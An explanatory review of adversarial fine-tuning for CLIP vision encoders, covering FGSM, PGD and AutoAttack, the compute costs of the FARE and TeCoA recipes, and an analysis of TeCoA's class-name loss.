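# Cheap adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained vision and vision-language models

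## Background: CLIP, adversarial images and adversarial training

Adversarial fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that makes a pretrained vision model harder to fool. Someone who knows the inner workings of an image classifier can make it misclassify a photograph by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. The best-tested defence is to train the model on such altered images, but doing this from the start of training takes a lot of computation. Briefly fine-tuning a large pretrained model on altered images takes less.

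Much of the research on adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained vision-language models uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two neural networks. The vision encoder turns an image into a vector, called its embedding, and the text encoder does the same for text. Both embeddings are in the same vector space, so a program can compare an image directly with a sentence.

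### How CLIP learns and classifies

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss falls as the N true pairs become more similar and the N² − N mismatched pairs become less similar. With batches of 32,768 pairs, this amounts to picking the right caption for each image out of 32,768 candidates, and the right image for each caption. The largest Vision Transformer in the series took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs.

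Classification reuses the same comparison. Suppose a dataset has K classes. For each class k, the user writes a prompt tₖ such as "a photo of a [class]" and passes it through the text encoder. With φ for the vision encoder and ψ for the text encoder, the predicted class of an image x is

ŷ = argmaxₖ cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

that is, the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity with the image. Take a photograph of a cat and three classes, with invented similarities of 0.27 for "a photo of a cat", 0.22 for "a photo of a dog" and 0.15 for "a photo of a truck". CLIP picks "cat". To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor and applies a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one. If the factor is 100, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues set, "cat" gets a probability of about 99.3%. A confident classification can therefore rest on a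 gap of 0.05 in cosine similarity.

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the dataset being tested, although its 400 million web training images almost certainly include common objects such as cats. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Some of that accuracy depends on the wording of the prompts. The word "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by putting class names into the photo prompt, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts. CLIP remained weak on specialised material such as satellite pictures and tissue slides. The robustness tests include both kinds of image, so a low score on them may have little to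 do with any attack.

The prompt embeddings stay fixed once the text encoder has computed them, so only the vision encoder has to process new input. The same vision encoder works with any list of classes. It can also encode images for a vision-language assistant, a language model that answers questions about pictures. A weakness in the encoder affects all of these uses, and repairing the encoder could in principle fix them all.

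### What counts as an adversarial image

An adversarial image is a slightly altered copy z of an image x that the classifier gets wrong. "Slightly" needs a definition, and the usual one limits the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The ℓ∞ norm on the left is the largest difference in any colour value in the image. The bound ε is the perturbation radius. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write the radius in 255ths. At ε = 4/255, a stored value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124, and every other value in the image can change by up to 4 at the same time.

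For ImageNet, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use a radius of 4/255 in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, because the true class of the picture should stay the same under changes that small. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and think that a user paying close attention could notice 4/255. The standard setting also gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, including its weights. But it only allows small ℓ∞ changes, while a real attacker could instead rotate the picture or shift its colours. Croce and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small ℓ∞ changes as necessary but not sufficient for a robust model.

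### Finding one: FGSM and PGD

Training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the model gives the correct class y a low probability. To find an adversarial image, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of the image x to raise that loss. With CLIP, this means computing the gradient of the loss back through the vision encoder to the image, while keeping the prompt embeddings fixed.

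Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed doing this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number for each pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would increase the loss and negative if lowering it would. FGSM moves each value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other change within the radius could increase it more.

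The formula may also explain why such tiny changes matter. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the FGSM change shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, so their typical effect would grow only with the square root of n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, that effect would be about 388 times smaller than FGSM's if the weights are of equal size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. FGSM relies on a linear approximation and still fools deep networks, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

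Real networks do bend, so the direction that looked worst at x may be a poor guide a few steps away. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, FGSM's design aims at speed and not at the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 121, 122, 123 and 124, and then stops. If the gradient's sign flips along the way, the value reverses direction, which cannot happen with FGSM. Attackers often start from a random point within the radius and may repeat the procedure from several such points.

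PGD could in principle settle on a weak attack and miss a much stronger one nearby. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on small-image datasets by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but reached very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better than PGD.

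### Measuring robustness, and what AutoAttack adds

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the radius. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound because a stronger attack might cause more errors, so a high score can result from a weak attack as well as from a good defence.

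The conjecture about PGD needs care in practice, because PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness scores to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. When a model gives the right class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero and can be rounded to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant can cause this problem without changing the model's decisions or making it more robust.

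Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the earlier ones:

- APGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD again, with a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that multiplying the scores by a constant has no effect. This version tries to push the image into each of nine chosen wrong classes.
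- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the classification.
- Square Attack, which queries the model up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, which rules out errors from poor tuning. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with it and, for all but two, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models. *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes the RobustBench ranking as the most widely used for adversarial robustness. Work on CLIP often uses only some of AutoAttack's attacks, or plain PGD with a few steps, and scores from these different tests are not directly comparable.

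### What happens to CLIP without a defence

Schlarmann and colleagues tested a large CLIP model on 13 zero-shot datasets, using the two APGD attacks with 100 steps each. Average accuracy fell from 73.1% on unaltered images to 0.0% under attack at a radius of 2/255. Even on STL-10, an easy dataset of everyday objects in ten classes, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.0%, whereas random guessing would have scored about 10%. The attack mainly steers the embedding towards a wrong prompt rather than blurring CLIP's information about the picture.

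A weaker attack on a less accurate CLIP model gave nearly the same result. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, used ten steps of PGD on 16 datasets. Average accuracy fell from 61.51% to 2.70% at 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record, and to 0.09% at 4/255. When they added random noise of up to 4/255 to the clean images instead, accuracy was still 61.61%. The attack therefore works because thousands of tiny changes are chosen to act together, not because of their size, much as one would expect from the linear argument.

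In the cat example, the attacker has to close a gap of only 0.05. An altered photograph with similarities of 0.21 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.16 for "truck" would be classified as a dog, with a probability of about 98%. Nothing in CLIP's pretraining discourages this. The loss rewards good matches between ordinary images and their texts, and the only data augmentation Radford and colleagues used was random cropping. They reported that zero-shot CLIP is much more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy, but they were measuring robustness to natural differences between datasets, such as a change from photographs to sketches. That is very little evidence of robustness to an attacker who uses the model's gradients to alter an image.

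### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization finds the change δ within the radius that most increases the loss on an image, and the outer minimization chooses weights that keep the average loss low under these changes. E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ stands for the average over images x and their correct classes y. In each training step, the program attacks the current batch, usually with PGD, and then updates the weights on the attacked images as in ordinary training. It has to compute new attacks for each batch because the weights have changed since the last one.

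Training on images with random noise protects a network far less than training on adversarial images. On a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 89.4% under FGSM for an ordinary network. Training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%, while training on images with random changes of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%. However, training with a single-step attack such as FGSM can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model resists the attack used in training but fails against PGD.

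Adversarial training is still the de facto standard for building robust models from scratch, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), but it takes a lot of compute. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so a ten-step attack adds ten such pairs of passes to the one in an ordinary training step. At that rate, CLIP's 12 days of training on 256 GPUs would become 132. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, which increases the compute further.

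Fine-tuning limits the compute-heavy adversarial training loop to a short final stage. Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. Starting from a pretrained encoder matters as much as the saved compute, because the encoder already handles a huge range of subjects that no labelled dataset covers. The approach is risky because the attacked images come from one fairly narrow dataset, while the user wants protection on all kinds of images. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) posed this problem for CLIP and reported an average robustness gain of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes fine-tuning the encoder as a cost-effective approach.

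Some researchers prefer not to change the encoder. Xing and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning is slow, overfits to the fine-tuning dataset and lowers accuracy on clean images, and they recommend using it sparingly. Their defence instead alters each image at test time to push its embedding away from where an attacker may have moved it. This raised average accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17% without any training. However, the attacker in that test knew the model but not the defence, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed around the defence might defeat it. Adversarial fine-tuning puts the defence in the weights, so an attacker with full access to the model also has full access to the defence.

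## What adversarial fine-tuning costs

Most of the computation in adversarial fine-tuning goes into finding attacks, not into updating the model on them. The easiest way to estimate the total is to count forward-backward passes, in which the computer runs an image through the network and then works back to the gradient. Each image needs one pass per PGD step and one for the weight update:

passes = epochs × images × (attack steps + 1)

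An epoch is one run through the whole training set.

### Three recipes on ImageNet

FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), by Schlarmann and colleagues, trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean image. Training runs for two epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. In each epoch, every image takes ten passes for the attack and one for the weight update, so the total is 2 × 1.28 million × 11, or about 28 million passes.

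*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* introduced the older TeCoA recipe (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which trains the encoder to match attacked images with their class names. The original run used much shorter attacks of two steps each but lasted ten epochs, so it still needed about 38 million passes. A hypothetical two-epoch run with a single-step attack would need about 5 million.

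CLIP's pretraining ran for 32 epochs over 400 million images without any attacks, which is 12.8 billion passes.

| Recipe | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes | Share of CLIP's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 2 | 10 | 28.2 million | 0.22% |
| Original TeCoA | 10 | 2 | 38.4 million | 0.30% |
| Single-step run (hypothetical) | 2 | 1 | 5.1 million | 0.04% |

The result for FARE agrees with Schlarmann and colleagues' figure of about 0.2%. Their figure must include the attack steps, because two epochs of ImageNet without attacks would be only 0.02%.

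Schlarmann and colleagues also retrained TeCoA with their own schedule of two epochs and ten attack steps, which they describe as using the same number of passes as the original. That is true if you count only attack steps, since each image gets 20 under either schedule. Including weight updates, the original takes 30 passes per image and theirs takes 22. At a radius of 1/255, both versions averaged 38.2% robust accuracy on the zero-shot datasets, so using fewer passes did not lower accuracy there. But Schlarmann's team used their own training settings throughout, so the schedule may not be the whole explanation.

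### What the count leaves out

A pass through a larger encoder takes more compute. The original TeCoA run used ViT-B/32, a small CLIP encoder that splits a 224 by 224 image into 49 patches. FARE's main runs used ViT-L/14, which splits the same image into 256 patches and has more layers. TeCoA's 38 million passes therefore took much less compute in total than FARE's 28 million. The percentages in the table only compare each recipe with pretraining the same encoder. Higher resolution also takes more compute, because ViT-L/14 would process 576 patches at 336 by 336 pixels.

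FARE also needs a frozen copy of the original encoder to supply the target embeddings. The copy adds one forward pass per image and no backward pass, which is little compared with eleven full passes, but it also takes up memory. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which uses a different fine-tuning method without attacks, reports 586 MB for a frozen ViT-B/16, on top of about 6.4 GB for ordinary fine-tuning.

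Leaving out the text encoder has the opposite effect on the comparison, because it understates the compute used in pretraining. Pretraining included training the text encoder on a caption for every image, whereas TeCoA can encode its 1,000 class prompts once and FARE doesn't use the text encoder at all.

Memory can limit a run even when the number of passes looks manageable. FARE computes its loss only on the class token, a single vector that summarises the image, although assistants such as LLaVA use the vectors for all the patches. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including every vector in the loss, but this took more memory and computation without improving the results.

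### Why the attacks dominate

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) gives the clearest timings. It reports fine-tuning Swin-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a small dataset of everyday objects, using one Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU. It compares training without attacks, with FGSM and with seven-step PGD.

| Hours on one A100 | No attacks | FGSM | Seven-step PGD |
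|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights | 2.26 | 3.86 | 13.50 |
| Training only the last layer | 0.71 | 2.33 | 11.98 |

Seven attack steps and one update make eight passes, so by the formula PGD should take eight times as long as ordinary training. The measured factor was only 6.0 because an attack step takes less time than a full training pass. Between the FGSM and PGD columns, six extra steps added about 9.6 hours, or 1.6 hours per step, while ordinary training took 2.26 hours. An attack step therefore takes about 0.7 times as long as a full training pass, probably because it needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the weights. If the same ratio holds for CLIP, the estimate for FARE falls from 0.22% to about 0.16% of the pretraining compute.

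Each attack step takes 1.6 hours whether all the weights are trained or only the last layer, because calculating how each pixel affects the loss requires working back through every layer, including frozen ones. Training only the last layer saves about 1.5 hours with or without attacks, which is 69% of an ordinary run but only 11% of a PGD run. Making the attacks takes 83% of a PGD run's time when all the weights are trained and 94% when only the last layer is.

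Zhao and Bagchi started from a Swin-B that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet, and these hours don't include that training.

Attacks can take up most of the training time for text encoders too. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes training CLIP's text encoder on sentences with altered characters. An existing attack took 118 seconds to process a batch of 128 sentences, and a faster search cut this to about 3 seconds. Training with the faster search gave almost the same robust accuracy, 59.8% instead of 60.2%.

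### Four ways to save

According to the formula, using fewer attack steps, epochs or images reduces computing time. Training fewer parameters, as with prompts or adapters, also reduces it, but only by speeding up the final update. Even if that update had taken no time, Zhao and Bagchi's PGD run would have been only 17% shorter. Prompts and adapters may still be worth using for other reasons, such as memory or accuracy.

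In a ten-step recipe like FARE, the attack is the obvious first place to save compute. Cutting it from ten steps to one reduces the passes per image from eleven to two, a factor of 5.5. Based on the Swin-B timings, the saving would be about a factor of 4.7. Zhao and Bagchi measured an average fourfold saving when they replaced seven-step PGD with FGSM, with little loss of robust accuracy, although single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting.

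The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the radius. FARE uses steps of 1/255, so a pixel can reach the edge of the allowed range in one step at a radius of 1/255 but needs at least four at 4/255. Two steps are common at the smaller radius, for example in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. Schlarmann and colleagues noted that two or three steps are enough in ImageNet training runs of 300 epochs, but they suspected that a short run might need stronger attacks to compensate. They used ten steps without testing fewer, so their experiments don't show how many FARE needs.

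Once the attack is down to one or two steps, cutting epochs or images saves more compute than cutting another step. Going from two steps to one reduces the number of passes by a third, while halving the epochs or the images reduces it by half. Some experiments in *LORE* (2025), which adds a constraint to FARE to protect clean accuracy, use a 100-class subset with roughly a tenth of ImageNet's images. A FARE run on this subset with five epochs and ten steps needs about 7 million passes, a quarter as many as the original recipe.

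*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) applied FARE to a vision-language assistant with 20 billion parameters, using 9,000 batches of 24 images and two attack steps. This comes to 216,000 images and about 650,000 passes, or 860,000 if the extra loss on clean images needs its own pass. Either total is less than a thirtieth of FARE's original count. The batches were small partly because the model's embeddings are large. The paper tested the resulting model on only 200 images, so its results are weak evidence that such a short run is generally enough.

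### GPU-hours in recent papers

Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, timed four recipes for fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with two-step PGD, using two RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards. TeCoA took 23.5 minutes per epoch, so a full run of ten epochs would take just under four hours, or about 8 GPU-hours. Their own method, AGFT, took 26.0 minutes per epoch, about 11% longer, because it makes one extra forward pass through a frozen copy of the original CLIP to get target probabilities. The percentage should be smaller with ten attack steps.

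Two other recipes, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, use more passes per update and took 34.4 and 39.8 minutes per epoch. At that rate, a run of TGA-ZSR would need about 13 GPU-hours. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which introduced PMG-AFT, reports that the method takes 298 seconds longer per epoch than TeCoA on a smaller version of ImageNet.

Larger encoders cost far more. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), whose recipe uses detailed image descriptions in place of class names, gives these figures for A100 GPUs:

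| Job | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 | 1 | about 10 hours | 10 |
| Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 | 4 | about 6 days | 576 |
| Describing the ImageNet images with an 8-billion-parameter model | 2 | about 10 days | 480 |

ViT-L/14 needs roughly five times as much computation per image as ViT-B/16, so encoder size alone can't explain the 58-fold increase from 10 to 576 GPU-hours. The larger run may also have used more epochs or attack steps, or used the hardware less efficiently.

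The 576 GPU-hours are also a larger share of CLIP's pretraining than the 0.2% figure suggests. CLIP was pretrained for 12 days on 256 GPUs, or about 74,000 GPU-hours, and 576 is 0.8% of that. OpenAI used an older and slower type of GPU, so the share would be higher still after adjusting for speed. Counting passes is the fairer way to compare recipes, but a lab with four GPUs has to budget for hours.

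For the smaller encoder, writing the descriptions took 48 times as many GPU-hours as the fine-tuning. Using a 2-billion-parameter model shortened the writing to three or four days, and anyone can reuse the descriptions. Still, a recipe that needs few training passes may use most of its compute to prepare the data.

The timings also allow a rough estimate of the training time for FARE on ViT-B/16. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* gives about 1 hour and 50 minutes for an ordinary ImageNet epoch on one A100. If an attack step again takes 0.7 times as long as a training pass, two epochs would take about 30 hours with ten attack steps and about six hours with one. This assumes that the GPU isn't waiting for images to load. If it were, an attack step would take less time relative to an ordinary training pass.

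### Paying once for many tasks

The training hours above produce an encoder that other programs can share. Without a shared encoder, every new task needs its own adversarial fine-tuning, which *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes as unscalable and costly. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned Swin-B separately for five datasets, and with PGD and all weights trained, the five runs add up to 48 hours on an A100. A sixth dataset would need another run, whereas a robust CLIP encoder would need only a new list of prompts to handle it.

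Schlarmann and colleagues put the same FARE encoder into two assistants, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, without retraining either. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies the two-epoch recipe to other CLIP encoders and uses them to measure how similar two images look. None of these uses requires repeating the adversarial fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning compute per task falls as more programs adopt the encoder.

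Each encoder needs a separate fine-tuning run for each perturbation radius. FARE at 2/255 and FARE at 4/255 are separate runs, and an assistant whose developers have altered its vision encoder needs its own run. Choosing the settings takes extra runs too, and Schlarmann and colleagues did their search on ViT-B/32 because ViT-L/14 required too much compute. For the largest encoders, even one run can require too much compute, which is why *Robustness in Both Domains* left out CLIP's ViT-bigG image encoder.

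Testing, by contrast, has to be repeated for each task. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of 14 classification datasets, with 100 steps per attack. If the targeted attack tries nine wrong classes, an image that withstands every attack needs 1,000 steps, so a very robust model could require up to 14 million passes at a single radius, half as many as FARE's training. Assistants are slower to test because each step also involves the language model. An earlier attack on OpenFlamingo took about five hours for 200 images. Schlarmann and colleagues cut this to 40 minutes by trying quick attacks first and running slower ones only on the images that withstood them. They still measured only clean performance on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, because testing its robustness would have taken too much computation.

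## Fine-tuning against class names: TeCoA

Adversarial fine-tuning needs a target output for each attacked image. TeCoA uses the name of the image's class. Chengzhi Mao, Scott Geng and three colleagues proposed it in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, posted in December 2022 and presented at ICLR 2023. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues called it the only existing method for making CLIP's vision encoder robust. There are many alternatives now, but *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still starts its account of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP with TeCoA.

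### One training step

TeCoA freezes the text encoder and changes only the vision encoder. On ImageNet, the procedure is:

1. Put each of the 1,000 class names into a prompt such as "This is a photo of a [class]", pass the prompts through the text encoder and store the embeddings.
2. Take a batch of labelled images and use PGD to alter each one, within the perturbation radius, so that it matches the right class name less well than before, relative to the other names.
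3. Update the vision encoder so that the altered images match their right names better.
4. Go back to step 2 with the next batch.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same loss, and push it in opposite directions. For an image z whose correct class is y, the loss is

L(y, z) = −log [ exp(s · cos(φ(z), ψ(tᵧ))) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) ]

The fraction in the brackets is the probability that CLIP gives the correct class, and s is the factor that multiplies the similarities before the softmax. The loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Over a whole training set of images xᵢ with classes yᵢ, the objective is

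min over φ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(yᵢ, z) ]

This is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training, applied to CLIP's zero-shot classifier.

The cat photograph from the background section had similarities of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.15 with "cat", "dog" and "truck" before the attack, which gives a loss of about 0.007 with s = 100. After the attack, the similarities were 0.21, 0.25 and 0.16, which gives a loss of about 4.0. *TIMA* (2024), a later method that builds on TeCoA, measures the same shift with a logit margin, which is the similarity with the closest wrong name minus the similarity with the right one. The margin goes from −0.05 to +0.04, and a positive margin means the model misclassifies the image.

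The update then has to undo this. The larger the error in a class's probability, the more the update changes the similarity to that class. The attacked photograph has a probability of 98.2% for "dog" and 1.8% for "cat", so the update pulls the embedding towards "cat" and away from "dog", each with a weight of 0.982. The weight for "truck" is only about 0.0001, so almost all of the correction goes into the confusion between "cat" and "dog" that the attack exploited.

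Schlarmann and colleagues leave out the factor s when they write down TeCoA's loss, but published study notes on *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* include it as a temperature τ, which is 1/s. Some scaling is needed because cosine similarities cover too narrow a range to give confident probabilities. Without s, the loss on the cat photograph would rise only from 1.04 to 1.10 under attack, and with 1,000 classes, the correct class would get a probability of only 0.7% even if the image matched its name perfectly and pointed directly away from all the others.

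### Why not an ordinary classification layer?

The final layer of a standard image classifier stores one vector per class and scores an image by comparing the image's embedding with each vector. Ordinary adversarial training updates these class vectors along with the rest of the network. TeCoA uses the same cross-entropy loss, but its class vectors are fixed text embeddings.

That makes little difference for classifying ImageNet photographs, but it matters when the test classes are new. A classification layer trained on ImageNet has no vectors for "forest" or "motorway" as seen from a satellite, so the user would have to collect labelled satellite pictures and train a new layer. TeCoA keeps CLIP's ability to handle new classes from prompts alone.

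Adversarial training with a learned layer doesn't tie the image embeddings to the text embeddings, which is a problem if the layer is then discarded and the model goes back to text prompts. If every image embedding and the layer's class vectors were rotated by 90 degrees in the same way, every score on ImageNet would stay the same, and so would the loss, but the image embeddings would point away from the texts that describe them. A short run of fine-tuning probably wouldn't go that far, but the loss doesn't penalize smaller shifts of this kind. With TeCoA, the class vectors can't rotate along with the images, so such a shift would raise the loss.

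*Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defences for CLIP, likewise says that standard adversarial training destroys zero-shot ability because it breaks the link between images and text that pretraining built. On his website, Mao also says that the key to the method is using the right language supervision in the training objective.

Mao and Yang (2023) argue in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context* that the structure of language lets robustness transfer to new classes. They contrast TeCoA with adversarial training on one-hot labels, which mark one class as right and all others as equally wrong, and argue that such training protects only the task it used. The contrast is a little misleading, because TeCoA's loss also marks one name as right and the rest as wrong. The structure comes from the positions of the names in the embedding space. The text encoder puts "husky"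 near "wolf" and far from "truck", so an image encoder that learns to keep attacked huskies near "husky" also keeps them in roughly the right area for "wolf". If wolves share most of their visual features with huskies, attacks on wolf photographs should become harder too.

This explanation is plausible for classes close to ImageNet's, but less so for more distant ones. Few ImageNet class names are close to "tissue slide with a tumour", so whether robustness carries over has to be tested on a wide range of datasets.

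### The original experiments

Mao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, they trained for ten epochs with stochastic gradient descent, using two-step PGD attacks at a radius of 1/255. TeCoA's robust accuracy, averaged over ImageNet and 15 datasets it had not trained on, was more than 31 points higher than the original CLIP's.

Including ImageNet, the training set, inflates the average, but not by much. The 16 datasets gained 31 points on average, or 496 in total. Even if robust accuracy on ImageNet had risen from 0% to 100%, the other 15 would have gained 26.4 points on average. Most of the improvement must therefore be on datasets that the encoder never saw during fine-tuning, which was the surprising part of the result.

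Mao and Yang give a lower figure in their poster, an average improvement of 24% over 16 datasets. They don't identify the model or baseline there, so it's unclear why the two figures differ. The 31-point figure is in the abstract of the conference paper and is the better one to use.

The experiments also varied both the loss and the method of adapting the model. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights of the vision encoder, while visual prompt tuning leaves them fixed and learns a small addition to the input. Mao and colleagues found that visual prompt tuning gave more zero-shot robustness when the loss made no use of text, but full fine-tuning gave more when the loss used the class names.

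The rotation argument may explain this. Full fine-tuning can move the embeddings a long way, which is harmful if the loss doesn't keep them aligned with the text. A visual prompt has far fewer trainable parameters, which limits both the damage from a bad loss and the benefit of a good one. The loss and the fine-tuning method should therefore be chosen together. Someone who tried full fine-tuning with an ordinary classification loss might conclude that changing the encoder's weights ruins CLIP, when the loss was the bigger problem.

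According to the study notes, *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* also tested different training set sizes and attack strengths, as well as training without human labels. Without those labels, TeCoA can use pseudo-labels, which are a model's own guesses about each image's class. The notes report that this still improved zero-shot robustness.

CLIP's own guesses can replace the labels, even though the best original CLIP model would guess wrong on nearly a quarter of ImageNet. A wrong guess is still the name that CLIP matches best with the clean image, so training on it teaches the encoder to give the attacked image the same answer as the clean one. That is most of what a defence against small changes has to do. Labels therefore matter less to TeCoA than its loss suggests, and the target could come from the original model instead.

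*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which proposes a rival method that also uses CLIP's text embeddings as fixed targets, objected that TeCoA had only been "shown to be effective under extremely tiny adversarial noise". That was fair for the original runs, which used a radius of 1/255, but TeCoA can also give some robustness at larger radii. Schlarmann and colleagues later trained TeCoA encoders at 2/255 and 4/255, and assistants that used these encoders kept part of their performance under attacks at 4/255. With the original CLIP, the same attacks reduced the assistants' performance to almost nothing.

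Those later encoders were trained on the revised schedule of two epochs and ten attack steps. The revision also replaced the original optimizer with AdamW, which adapts its step size to each weight. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* uses the revised settings for all its TeCoA runs, citing their better performance. Comparing papers requires checking which version each one used, because "TeCoA" can mean a ten-epoch run at 1/255 in one and a two-epoch run at 4/255 in another.

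### The first objection: only ImageNet's names are in the loss

Schlarmann and colleagues had two objections to TeCoA, and designed FARE to meet both. The first is that TeCoA's loss compares every attacked image with the same 1,000 text embeddings of ImageNet class names, and includes no other text. An update that improves the match with these names can also change the match with other names, without affecting the loss. Fine-tuning can therefore badly distort the encoder's behaviour on classes outside ImageNet. They think this explains why TeCoA loses so much clean accuracy on other zero-shot datasets.

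The first two steps follow from the formula. The third is only a claim that distortion can happen, and it depends on how the loss uses the 1,000 names. That many names would be enough to fix the encoder's output if the loss worked differently. An embedding from ViT-B/32 has 512 numbers, so if training held an image's similarities with all 1,000 names at their original values, the embedding could normally point in only one direction, and its similarity with every other text would be fixed as well.

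Cross-entropy doesn't hold the similarities at their original values. It falls whenever the right name moves further ahead of the others. The cat photograph's similarities could go from 0.27, 0.22 and 0.15 to 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05, and the loss would drop to practically zero. But the similarities would no longer show that a cat is more like a dog than like a truck. The photograph's similarity with "a sleeping animal" or "a photo taken indoors" could also have changed by any amount. So the weakness lies more in the loss, which has no term for keeping the original similarities, than in ImageNet having too few names.

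Images of other subjects are even less protected. The encoder uses the same weights for cats and satellite pictures, so an update computed from cats also changes how it handles satellite pictures. ImageNet lacks the satellite pictures and class names that would reveal the damage.

The last step, that this explains the lost accuracy, is harder to establish because ImageNet's photographs are also a narrow set, and training on any narrow set of attacked images might lower accuracy elsewhere. FARE helps separate the two explanations because it uses the same photographs without the class names. Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE keeps much more of CLIP's clean accuracy on other datasets, so at least part of the accuracy TeCoA loses must be due to its training target.

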